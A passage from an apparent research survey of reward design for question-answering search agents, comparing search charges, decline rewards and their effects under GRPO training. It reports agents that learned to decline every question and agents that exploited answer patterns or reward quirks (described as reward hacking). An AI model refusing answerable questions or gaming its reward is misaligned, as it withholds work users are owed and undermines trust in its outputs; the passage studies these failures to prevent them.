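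In MASH, the agent makes 16 attempts at each question, with at most five searches in each. The training program marks every attempt right or wrong by exact match. A correct attempt gets a discounted score that depends on *m*, the number of searches it used, and *n*, the fewest searches used in any correct attempt at that question. A wrong attempt gets 0. Standard GRPO then turns these scores into advantages.

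The three discounts are:

- *Exponential*: λ^(*m* − *n*), where λ is 0.5 for Natural Questions and 0.8 for the multi-hop sets.
- *OTC*: cos(*m*π / (2*m* + 5)) if some attempt was correct without searching (*n* = 0), and sin(*m*π / (*m* + *n*)) otherwise. The 5 is the search limit.
- *OTC-Strict*: the same as OTC, except that when *n* = 0 every attempt that searched earns nothing.

For a correct attempt, they work out as follows:

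| | No search | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC, *n* = 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Exponential (λ = 0.5), *n* = 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| OTC-Strict, *n* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OTC and OTC-Strict, *n* = 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Exponential (λ = 0.5), *n* = 1 | – | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An attempt therefore incurs no penalty for searches up to the fewest used in any successful attempt. The weakness, as *CARE-PO* (2026) points out, is that this reference count comes from the agent's own attempts and changes as the agent does. If the agent stops finding the one-search route to an answer, the two-search route is no longer penalized.

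Gul and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a reward answers from memory exactly when its chance of being right from memory is higher than the best average reward it could get by searching. (If the two are equal, either choice is optimal.) In their proof, a policy's average reward on a question is a weighted average of what it earns with no searches, with one, with two and so on, so it does best by always using the number of searches that earns the most. A correct answer from memory always keeps its full reward, so the average reward for answering from memory is the chance of being right.

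On the findable question from the earlier examples, an agent that always answers after searching is right 60% of the time. With a discount of 0.90, its expected reward is 0.54, so it should answer from memory only if memory is right more than 54% of the time. The proof assumes that the discount for a given attempt is fixed, but in training it depends on what the other attempts did, which matters a good deal.

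### What MASH's agents learned

Gul and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model separately on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. A second language model judged the answers in the final tests. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the average number of searches.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (Search-R1) | 57.3%, 1.00 | 56.3%, 3.00 | 45.4%, 2.98 |
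| OTC | 58.9%, 1.00 | 44.8%, 0.81 | 39.6%, 1.57 |
| OTC, warm start | 59.8%, 1.00 | 55.4%, 1.14 | 46.0%, 1.60 |
| Exponential | 57.6%, 1.00 | 41.5%, 0.71 | 9.7%, 0 |
| Exponential, warm start | 54.4%, 0.65 | 53.8%, 1.07 | 44.3%, 1.53 |
| OTC-Strict | 52.4%, 0.49 | 27.0%, 0 | 10.4%, 0 |
| OTC-Strict, warm start | 56.4%, 0.64 | 53.3%, 1.10 | 46.2%, 1.64 |

On Natural Questions, the agent trained with the mild OTC discount searched exactly once on every question, with or without a warm start, so it did not learn when to search. With OTC-Strict and a warm start, the agent answered 36.4% of the questions from memory. It was right on 57.4% of those and on 55.8% of the questions where it searched once. An agent that skipped searches at random would have done far worse on its memory answers, since an agent trained without a search tool got only 26.0% of the whole set right.

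The OTC-Strict agent made 36 fewer searches per 100 questions than the warm-started OTC agent, but it also gave 3.4 fewer correct answers. This trade is worthwhile only if a search costs more than about a tenth of the value of a correct answer, and the threshold is higher if wrong answers do harm. For the invented trivia service, with *w* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the OTC-Strict agent would save 3.6 in search costs per 100 questions but lose about 5.2 through its extra errors.

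The benefit is clearer on the multi-hop sets, where the warm-started agents came close to or slightly exceeded the accuracy of the agent trained without a search charge, while making between a third and just over half as many searches.

### Warm starts for varied searching

Without a warm start, the harsher discounts could make the agent stop searching altogether. This happened on HotpotQA under OTC-Strict and on 2WikiMultiHopQA under both harsher discounts. In these cases, the agent's accuracy fell to about that of an agent with no search tool.

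The warm start that prevented this needed only 1,000 training questions from each set. Gul and colleagues randomly assigned each question zero, one or two searches, and forced a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, to make exactly that many before answering. The larger model tried each question five times, and they kept one correct attempt if there was one. They then trained the small model to imitate these attempts.

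The examples carried no information about which questions the small model could answer without searching. About 35% of them ended in a wrong answer, and the number of searches was unrelated to the question. After the warm start alone, the model requested a search on about two-thirds of the questions in Natural Questions, and it did so almost equally often whether the base model always got the question right or never did. The warm start had taught it to vary its number of searches, so GRPO had different attempts to compare, but the model still had to learn when to search through reinforcement learning.

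The HotpotQA results show why the variety matters. Without a warm start, the OTC agent searched once on 80.2% of the questions and more than once on only 0.3%, even though the questions are multi-hop. With a warm start, it searched more than once on 34.8%. Accuracy after a single search also rose, from 40.0% to 58.2%, presumably because the agent now searched a second time on harder questions.

Gul and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA comparison with two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. With plain OTC, both models again searched exactly once per question. With warm-started OTC-Strict, they answered some questions from memory, some after one search and some after several searches, and accuracy rose by 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B.

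### A helper that is always right

Training with a better search tool makes the reward less noisy, but a perfect tool can teach the agent to rely on it too much. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search tool with a helper that returned the correct answer, every run learned to ask for help on every question within 50 training steps, whichever discount it used and despite a warm start.

They argue that the best policy would still answer known questions from memory, and that the agents failed to discover it because always asking is so easy to find. But the discounts also favour always asking. Once every attempt in a group asks exactly once, *n* is 1 and no attempt's reward is discounted. Each attempt earns 1, the highest possible reward, so the agent has nothing to gain by trying its memory.

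Measuring the discount from zero searches would make always asking worse than the best policy, but it might not fix the training. If all 16 attempts ask once, they all get the same discount, and GRPO cancels it out. An agent that never tries its memory can't learn from any of these rewards that its memory would have been enough. An ordinary search tool avoids this problem because it sometimes fails, so an answer from memory can earn a higher reward.

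### A search request as a decline

Gul and colleagues found a second use for an agent that searches selectively. They took away its search tool and counted any request to search as a decline. This let the agent decline questions even though it had never had an "I don't know" option or a reward for declining.

MASH was compared with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer one over the other. Building the pairs required first sampling ten answers to each question to find out what the base model knew, preparation that MASH does not need. DPO then trained the model to prefer the correct answer on questions it could sometimes answer and to prefer declining on the rest.

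| | MASH, OTC-Strict | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: accuracy | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Natural Questions: precision | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA: precision | 59.9% | 53.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA: accuracy | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA: precision | 32.5% | 31.6% |

The two methods performed similarly, though MASH was a little more cautious on HotpotQA. DPO was better at telling known questions from unknown ones. On HotpotQA, it declined 85.9% of the questions that the base model never got right and 12.4% of those it always got right, while MASH declined 91.2% and 30.9%. The DPO cut-off for counting a question as known was a success rate of only 10%, which must have encouraged the model to answer. A higher cut-off might have raised its precision.

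On Natural Questions, more than 40% of the answers that each agent chose to give were wrong. MASH's high error rate follows from its reward, because the threshold for answering depends on how good the search tool is, not on how much harm an error does. If searching would earn the agent 0.54, it should answer from memory when it has a 55% chance of being right and ask to search when it has a 53% chance.

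The threshold for answering from memory is lowest where the search tool is useless. On the unfindable question from the earlier examples, an answer from memory is right 10% of the time, and searching raises that only to 10.2%. After a discount of 0.90, searching earns about 0.09 on average, compared with 0.10 for answering from memory, so the best policy is to answer from memory even though the answer will be wrong 90% of the time. A request to search can therefore stand in for declining only on questions where searching would help, and it often would not help on the questions that most need a decline.

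On unfamiliar question sets, the results depended heavily on the training set. A MASH agent trained on HotpotQA still discriminated fairly well on Natural Questions, declining 80.0% of the questions that the base model never got right and 28.3% of those it always got right. DPO again separated the two groups better and gave more correct answers without a tool, 24.4% against 18.3%. But when the MASH agent was given its search tool back, it answered 51.2% correctly.

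An agent trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA did much worse. On Natural Questions, it asked to search on about 40% of the questions in both groups, so its requests did not indicate what it knew. With its tool, it got 33.3% right, compared with 39.9% for a plain OTC agent trained on the same questions. Gul and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts specific to that training set. They had already removed the set's comparison questions from training and testing, because the answer was "no" so often that agents exploited the pattern. A designer who charges for searches should check for such patterns first, since the charge makes guessing without a search more attractive.

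### Charging only for unnecessary searches

A selective charge needs a measure of what each question requires. SAAS gets one by making the agent attempt every question in two ways. For each question it collects four attempts without the search tool and four with it, and sorts the question into one of three categories:

| Category | Condition | Charge on a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | At least two of the four attempts without the tool were correct | 0.05 for every search |
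| Need search | None was correct without the tool, and at least one was correct with it | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used |
| Undetermined | Anything else | None |

The reward for the answer is its F1 overlap score, and the search penalty applies only if the answer is fully correct. GRPO compares attempts with the tool only against each other, and does the same for attempts without it.

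Tang and colleagues address the failures of fixed charges in two further ways. First, they re-sort the questions throughout training, because the agent's abilities change. In their preliminary run, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Second, they let the agent learn to search with no charge, and introduce the charge only when its score on held-out questions stops improving.

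The main comparison is with an agent that trained on F1 alone. The figures are averages over seven question sets.

| | Accuracy, no charge | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, no charge | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

SAAS's 7B agent saved about 130 searches for each correct answer it lost, while MASH's OTC-Strict agent saved about ten. The comparison somewhat favors SAAS, because its agent trained without a search charge searched nearly three times per question, which left more unnecessary searches to cut.

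Tang and colleagues say the saving came without any loss of accuracy, and the averages nearly support this. But the 7B model's losses fell almost entirely on multi-hop questions, so some of the searches the agent gave up must have been useful. Its accuracy dropped from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA, from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 25.3% to 22.6% on MuSiQue, while it hardly changed on the three single-hop sets.

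Much over-searching also remained. The 7B agent trained without a search charge searched on all of the questions it could have answered from memory, and the SAAS agent still searched on 45.9% of them. The share of all searches made after the agent already had enough evidence fell from 15.4% to 6.3%.

Tang and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using the 3B model. When the charge applied from the start of training, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, while the average number of searches fell only from 1.13 to 0.95. When they sorted the questions only once, before training, accuracy was 42.8%. Accuracy also depended on how many tool-free successes were needed to put a question in the no-search category. It was 43.1% when one success was enough, which lets a single lucky guess mark a question as known, 43.7% when three were needed, and 43.0% when four were needed.

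A lucky guess can still distort the penalty in the need-search category. If the agent guesses correctly without searching in one of the attempts where it has the tool, the fewest searches among correct attempts is zero, so every other correct attempt is penalized for all of its searches. This has little effect because the penalty is only 0.05 per search.

### Training the decision separately

Lin and colleagues' method, AdaSearch, does not charge for searches. It first trains one model to answer questions under two sets of instructions, one that forbids searching and one that allows it. Under both, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model then attempts each training question several times from memory. Questions it gets right at least half the time are labeled "yes", meaning that memory is enough, and the rest are labeled "no". In a second stage, the model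 learns to reason about a question and predict its label, again for a reward of 1 or 0. In use, the model first predicts the label and then follows the matching instructions.

With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, AdaSearch reached an average accuracy of 36.0%, compared with 33.2% for the fixed charge and 38.1% for no charge. It was correct in 45.1% of the answers it gave from memory, compared with 36.1% under the fixed charge. Across the models tested, it searched 34–38% less than the agent with no charge but slightly more than the agent with the fixed charge, which may explain part of its accuracy advantage over the latter.

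The explicit decision also makes the agent easier to check. Lin and colleagues had two language models read 500 attempts at Natural Questions and judge whether the agent had reasoned about its own knowledge and reached a clear conclusion about it. AdaSearch passed in 44% or 48% of the attempts, depending on the judge, compared with 17% or 21% for the fixed-charge agent.

A designer can set the cut-off for "yes" directly. When Lin and colleagues raised it above one half, the agent searched more and its accuracy rose. But the label depends only on how often the agent's memory is right. If memory is right 40% of the time and searching 10%, AdaSearch will still send the agent to search. SAAS also checks whether searching works, so it would not label that question as needing a search.

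Lin and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an agent's choice to search or not matched a label made before training. The agent's accuracy was 34.1%, and they suspect that the labels went out of date as it learned. Tang and colleagues' result with fixed categories is consistent with this explanation.

### Wrong guesses and hopeless searches

All of these methods reduce searching, but none penalises a wrong answer. On Natural Questions, 42.6% of the answers the warm-started OTC-Strict agent gave from memory were wrong. In training, each of these wrong answers would have received a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer given after searching.

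Comparing attempts can make guessing more attractive still. The following figures are inferences from the OTC-Strict formula, not experimental results. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 30% of the time from memory and 60% of the time after one search, and four other attempts in the group answer from memory. An attempt that searches keeps its reward only if all four are wrong, which has a 0.7^4, or 24%, chance of happening. Searching then earns 0.24 × 0.6, or about 0.14, on average, while guessing earns 0.30. If none of the other attempts had answered from memory, searching would have earned the full 0.60.

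Guessing becomes more favorable as it becomes more common. In a group of 16 where the other 15 attempts all search, a memory answer beats a search only if memory is right more than 60% of the time. That threshold falls to about 20% if five of the other attempts answer from memory, and to about 11% if all 15 do. An agent that drifts toward guessing can get stuck there, even on questions where searching would double its accuracy.

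Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, one guesses correctly from memory, nine are correct after a search and six are wrong. Under OTC-Strict, the guess has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other 15 attempts has −0.26, so training discourages each well-supported correct answer as strongly as each wrong one.

This may be part of why the OTC-Strict agents stopped searching on the multi-hop sets. It can't be the whole reason, because the exponential discount also reduced searching to zero on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and at λ = 0.8 a correct answer after searching always keeps most of its reward. There the agent had probably not learned to search well enough to earn more reward by searching. SAAS keeps its search penalty small, so searching can still earn more than guessing. On the same question, a correct answer after one search earns at least 0.95, so the expected reward is at least 0.57 for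 searching, compared with 0.30 for guessing.

Charging only correct attempts leaves another gap. If no search can find the answer, the agent will almost always be wrong, so it can use up its whole search allowance and almost never be charged. SAAS would put a question that all eight attempts got wrong in the undetermined category, but the category makes no difference, since no attempt was correct enough to be charged. Even so, the 7B SAAS agent averaged only 1.30 searches on MuSiQue, where it got 22.6% of the questions right, so it seems to have learned to limit its searches from questions where it was charged.

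Lin and colleagues also tested an earlier reward, IKEA, that goes further by rewarding failed searches. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the agent searched and 0 if it did not, so the agent has a reason to search before guessing even when its answer would be wrong either way. The bonus for agreeing with a label also encourages searching on questions labelled as needing a search, because the agent receives it whether or not its answer is correct. But both rewards also encourage the agent to search for an answer that doesn't exist.

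The alternative is to charge every attempt for its searches, right or wrong. Hopeless searches then lower the score, but when all the attempts at a question fail, the one that guessed immediately scores highest, and GRPO makes immediate guessing more likely. An error penalty doesn't help in such a group because it lowers every score equally. The agent can learn something better only if one of the attempts declines and scores higher than a wrong answer does.

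## Why a fixed decline reward can make an agent decline everything

The simplest way to make declining score higher than a wrong answer is to give declining the same reward on every question. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the best-known version, the *ternary reward*, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In the notation used here, *w* is 1 and *a* is 0, so the answer threshold is 50%. Other designers give 0 for a wrong answer and a positive reward for declining. The threshold then equals the decline reward, so with a reward of 0.05 an agent should decline only if its best answer has less than a 5% chance of being right.

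Both versions have produced useful agents. Both have also produced agents that decline every question, or nearly every one.

### Where the ternary reward worked

Wei and colleagues trained two models on questions with and without retrieved passages. The models didn't run searches of their own. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with a reward of −1 for declining as well as for a wrong answer. These are the averages over four question sets, with passages supplied:

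| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declining scores −1 | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ternary | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, declining scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ternary | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Each model avoided more than three wrong answers for every correct answer it gave up, which is worthwhile at a threshold of 50%. The loss of accuracy was largest on MuSiQue, the hardest set, where the ternary Qwen model declined about 83% of the questions and its accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 22.8% for the other Qwen model.

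Wei and colleagues also tracked how often the model declined within GRPO groups during training. Declining became steadily more common in groups with only wrong and declined attempts, but less common in groups with at least one correct attempt. The reward's effect on declining therefore depended on whether the model could answer the question.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the ternary reward as a baseline for two 8-billion-parameter models, again without a search tool, and training didn't collapse either. The Llama version averaged 67.1% accuracy on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests for declining, but after only 20 training steps, which is too few to show that the reward is stable.

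### Where fixed rewards failed

Gul and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model with the ternary reward, gave it no search tool, and judged correctness by exact match. On all three of their question sets, the model was declining every question within 25 training steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested positive decline rewards on a search agent built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it with and without a warm start on 5,000 successful attempts by a larger model, GPT-oss-120b. The percentages are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

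| Warm start | Decline reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| No | 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | – |
| No | 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | – |
| No | 0.20 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 92.1% | – |
| Yes | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Yes | 0.20 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Yes | 0.40 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Yes | 0.60 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
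| Yes | 0.80 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 74.7% |

Without a warm start, even the smallest decline reward made the agent decline every question. This was a failure of training, because declining everything earns only 0.05 per question under that reward, while the agent trained with no decline reward would have earned about 0.49.

The warm start prevented the collapse, but the agent followed the threshold only loosely. At a reward of 0.20, it gave 6.4 fewer correct answers and 16.3 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than at 0. About 28% of the answers it gave up would therefore have been correct, although it should have declined only those with less than a 20% chance of being correct. At 0.80, it answered too often. A quarter of its answers were wrong, although it should have answered only when the chance of being correct was at least 80%.

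A high decline rate can also be the behavior that the reward favors. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a fixed decline reward of 0.5, and it declined 53.1% of questions and answered 30.6% correctly. With their full method, it declined 16.8% and answered 44.8% correctly. At 0.5 per decline, the fixed-reward agent's average reward was about 0.57 per question, compared with 0.53 for the full method's agent and 0.45 for one trained only for correctness. Liu and colleagues describe the fixed-reward result as reward hacking, but the agent had found a good policy for the reward it was given, so the mistake was probably in the size of the decline reward.

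### How a small reward takes over

The usual explanation for the collapse is that an untrained agent will probably fail if it searches, but always gets a fixed reward if it declines. To find where a film's director was born, for example, it has to write two good queries, read both sets of results and give the answer in the right form. If it fails at any of these steps, it scores 0. As the agent declines more often, it gets less practice at searching, so its chance of success stays low.

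That is only part of the explanation, because an agent that succeeds one time in five still earns four times as much on average by trying as by taking a decline reward of 0.05. The rest comes from how GRPO turns scores into advantages.

If one of 16 attempts declines and the other 15 are wrong, a decline reward of 0.05 gives the decline an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong attempt an advantage of −0.26. A reward of 0.5 would give the same advantages because, as with small search charges, GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group with no correct attempt, even a tiny decline reward therefore favors declining as strongly as a large one.

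The push away from declining is weaker. If four of the other 15 attempts are correct, the decline's advantage is only −0.47, so one group in which every answer was wrong cancels about eight groups like this.

The table below extends the calculation to a question on which every attempt to answer has the same chance of being right. It shows how low that chance must be for GRPO to make declining more common on average, with 16 attempts and a decline reward of 0.05. These figures come from the advantage formula, not from experiments.

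| Attempts that decline | GRPO favors declining if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 16% |
| 8 of 16 | 18% |
| 12 of 16 | 25% |
| 15 of 16 | 50% |

The designer intended a threshold of 5%, but in training it starts at about three times that and rises as declining spreads. In the last row, where 15 attempts decline and one answers, the answer has an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, so it has to be right more than half the time to become more common. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would restore the 5% threshold in every row, though these experiments didn't test that.

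The ternary reward doesn't have this distortion. Its scores for correct and wrong answers are equally far from its score for declining, so the threshold in training stays at 50%. Its weakness is that an untrained agent's chance of being right is below 50% on most questions. Gul and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the base model they used. From the distribution they report, the model's average chance of being right works out at about 30% on Natural Questions, 26% on HotpotQA and 7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

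On Natural Questions, answering everything would therefore earn about −0.40 per question, while declining everything earns 0. The best policy would earn about +0.19 by answering only the 27% of questions that the model got right at least six times in ten. To find that policy, the model has to learn which questions it knows. It can also improve its reward by declining everything, which requires learning nothing about the questions, and this model did so within 25 steps.

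Once every attempt in a group declines, the scores are equal whatever the decline reward is, so lowering it no longer helps.

Many training programs also use a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from its starting point. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that this penalty fails as a safeguard against collapse when it is most needed, because its gradient contains the same shrinking factor as the reward gradient. In the simplest case, with a single choice between answering and declining, that factor is the answer rate multiplied by the decline rate. It is 0.25 when the agent declines half the time and about 0.001 when it declines 99.9% of the time.

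The same paper argues that an agent can collapse while its output stays as random as before, since it can refuse every time but phrase the refusal in many ways. This fits Zhang and colleagues' runs, where they replaced the KL penalty with a fixed minimum on the randomness of the model's word choices, and the agents without a warm start still collapsed.

### Do early failures explain the collapse?

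The effect of a warm start in Zhang and colleagues' experiments supports the idea that early failures cause the collapse. After the warm start alone, the agent answered 53.0% of test questions correctly, so it had much less to gain from declining.

Their appendices don't report how often the untrained agent succeeded early in training, and some details count against a simple version of the account. They removed training questions that a model always failed or always answered correctly in a preliminary run. They don't say which model they ran, but if it was the untrained one, it had solved every remaining question at least once. They used a language model to judge answers, so exact matching can't be the cause. They also rewarded attempts for citing passages that supported the answer, apparently in every run, which should have made searching more attractive.

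The closest figures for early success come from Liu and colleagues, who prompted the same untrained model to search. It correctly answered 21.5% of MuSiQue questions and 43.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Zhang and colleagues trained on questions from both sets. Both averages are above the 16% in the table, so for declining to take over, the agent must have done much worse than average on many questions, learned to decline those, and then begun declining the rest. This is plausible, because success rates usually vary widely between questions, but it is not established.

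The warm start also made the agent decline less often at first. The untrained model declined nearly a fifth of the questions in Liu and colleagues' small test, while the agent declined essentially none after Zhang and colleagues' warm start. The warm start may therefore have worked partly by leaving GRPO with few declines to reinforce, but the experiments don't separate this from the effect of better searching.

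Another result from Liu and colleagues supports the part of the explanation about groups with no correct attempt. They trained an agent with a decline reward of 0.5 that applied only in such groups. The agent still declined 35.2% of questions and had an accuracy of 37.8%, compared with 45.1% for an agent trained only for correctness.

### Right answers marked wrong

Strict answer matching raises the threshold. Suppose the matcher accepts a share *r* of the answers that are really correct. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then has only a chance *p* × *r* of earning the reward, so the agent should answer only if

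*p* > answer threshold / *r*

Under the ternary reward, a matcher that accepts two-thirds of correct answers raises the threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. A matcher that accepts fewer than half makes declining the best choice even for an agent that is always right. Either matcher does less harm under a right-or-wrong reward, because the agent still does best by trying to answer.

Gul and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues' models also came to decline the vast majority of questions when exact match decided which answers were correct. This is probably the best evidence that the matcher matters, since the ternary reward had otherwise worked for Wei and colleagues. Exact match may also have caused the collapse in Gul and colleagues' own model, but they didn't repeat the run with a more lenient judge. Their model had no search tool, so failed searches didn't contribute to the collapse.

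### Changing the training data instead

A designer can also leave the decline reward at zero and add questions that have no answer. Zhang and colleagues replaced part of the training set with such questions and kept a right-or-wrong reward.

| Unanswerable questions | Declined, no warm start | Accuracy, no warm start | Declined, warm start | Accuracy, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
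| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

Rewarding declines on unanswerable questions amounts to a fixed decline reward for an agent that can't tell those questions from hard ones. Presumably a decline on an unanswerable question scored 1. If 30% of the questions are unanswerable, declining everything earns an average of 0.30 per question. Trying everything earns 0.70 times the agent's success rate on the other questions, so declining everything earns more when that rate is below 43%. This threshold is 25% if 20% of the questions are unanswerable, and 11% if 10% are.

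These figures fit the results surprisingly well. The untrained model's success rates of 21.5% on MuSiQue and 43.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA are well above 11%, and a 10% share did little harm. At a 20% share, the agent declined 47.1% of MuSiQue questions but only 22.2% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. At 30%, it declined 75.1% and 44.9%. The warm-started agent was right often enough from the beginning that declining everything would have lowered its score at any of these shares.

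The warm-started agent didn't learn to decline questions it was going to get wrong. Even with 30% unanswerable questions in training, 43% of its answers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it ignored the unanswerable questions, but their results don't quite show this. The test questions came from sets whose questions have answers, so the agent may still have learned to decline unanswerable ones.

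They also added declined attempts by the larger model to the supervised training data, without reinforcement learning. The agent declined 10.9% of test questions when these attempts made up 10% of the examples, 13.1% at 20% and 10.7% at 30%, so adding more hardly changed its behavior. A likely reason is that the examples show when the larger model declined, which is a poor guide to when the smaller one should.

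The first 10% still helped, reducing wrong answers from 47.0% to 36.6% while accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, several fixed decline rewards prevented more errors in total, but none prevented as many for each correct answer lost.

### Before adding a decline reward

The first precaution is to add the decline reward only after the agent has learned to search. The designer can teach it to search with a warm start, or by training on correctness alone until accuracy stops rising. Before adding the reward, the designer should run 16 attempts at each question in a sample of the training set and count the questions with no correct attempt. On those questions, any decline reward, however small, will favor declining. A low average success rate is also a warning, but a high one doesn't rule out a collapse.

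During training, the overall decline rate can hide premature declining. At a decline reward of 0.20, Zhang and colleagues' warm-started agent declined 23.9% of all questions, but it declined 40.0% of those in 2WikiMultiHopQA and only 19.5% of those in MuSiQue, which is much harder. Its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 46.7%, compared with 59.1% for the agent with no decline reward. A better measure is the decline rate on held-out questions that an agent trained for correctness has reliably answered by searching, for example in at least 12 of 16 attempts. That rate should stay close to zero.

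The designer should check it every few steps, because Gul and colleagues' models collapsed within 25 steps. The designer should also track how many groups consist entirely of declines and, if that number climbs quickly, return to an earlier copy of the model and resume training with a lower decline reward.

The answer matcher needs checking first. A person can grade a few hundred answers it rejected and a few hundred it accepted, estimate *r*, and calculate the threshold the agent will actually face. If *r* is low, a language model may be a better judge. Supervised examples can also teach the agent the expected wording, which is why Gul and colleagues replaced correct answers in their warm-start data with the reference text.

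The program that detects declines needs the same check. Gul and colleagues' program looked for phrases such as "do not know" and "abstain" in the final answer. An agent that wrote "no source names the director" would have scored −1, the same as if it had invented a name.

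## Adjusting the decline reward to the question

A fixed decline reward gives the same credit for declining a question the agent nearly always solves as for declining one it never solves. A designer can instead make the reward depend on how hard each question is for the agent being trained. Liu and colleagues' method, BAPO, estimates this difficulty from the attempts that GRPO has already collected. Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, estimates it before training starts.

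### How BAPO rewards a decline

In BAPO, the agent makes eight attempts at each question, with at most three searches in each. An answer's score is its F1 overlap with the reference text, and an attempt in the wrong format scores −1. A decline normally scores 0, but if none of the eight attempts scores above 0, each decline gets a bonus of 0.5.

Suppose six attempts at the question about *Winds of the Pampas* answer "Shanghai" and two decline. None of the answers earns credit, so each decline scores 0.5 and has an advantage of +1.73, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If one of the six had found the right country, the declines would have scored 0 and had an advantage of −0.38, the same as the remaining wrong answers.

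Liu and colleagues describe their F1 score as comparing characters. Taken literally, that would give "Shanghai" some credit for sharing a letter with "Italy", so the bonus, which requires "no credit", would almost never apply. Their agents did learn to decline, so the program presumably compares words or ignores small overlaps. Anyone who reuses the rule should first check how the program computes the score.

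On its own, the bonus made a 3B agent decline 35.2% of questions, so Liu and colleagues added rules for when to apply it:

- Early in training, the program withholds the bonus unless declines make up less than 5% of attempts. Below that level it applies the bonus, so that the agent doesn't stop declining altogether.
- When the score on held-out questions has stopped improving for five steps in a row, the program starts applying the bonus generally.
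- From then on, if eight attempts at a question produce neither a correct answer nor a decline, the program draws more attempts. It does this up to twice and stops as soon as it gets either one.
- It withholds the bonus from any group with four or more different answers, because Liu and colleagues take variety as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

In a run with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the decline rate fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps, while the agent was learning to search. It rose above 25% once the bonus applied generally.

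The extra sampling is used to find a decline to reward, but not to check one that the agent has already made. If one of the first eight attempts declines and the other seven are wrong, the decline gets its bonus because of those seven failures. Liu and colleagues found that the share of questions solved at least once kept rising with the number of attempts and levelled off at about 32, so the agent can solve some of the questions that it fails to solve in eight attempts.

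The rule about variety is harder to justify. An agent that gives four different answers to the same question is probably guessing, and a designer would usually want it to decline. The rule instead gives the bonus on questions where the agent keeps repeating the same few wrong answers.

### What BAPO's agents did

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, without a warm start. The table compares the resulting model with their plain GRPO agent, which was trained only for correctness. The plain agent never declined, so its accuracy and precision are the same. The decline rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

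| | Plain GRPO: accuracy and precision | BAPO: accuracy | BAPO: precision | BAPO: decline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 58.0% | 66.6% | 13% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.5% | 57.0% | 64.1% | 11% |
| MuSiQue | 29.5% | 29.5% | 38.8% | 24% |
| Bamboogle | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.5% | 6% |

On the 725 test questions, the plain agent gave about 370 correct answers and 355 wrong ones. The BAPO agent declined 104 questions and gave 361 correct answers and 260 wrong ones, which is 95 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer correct ones. The drop in wrong answers is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in correct answers is well within chance variation, so the true loss could be zero or a few times larger than 9.

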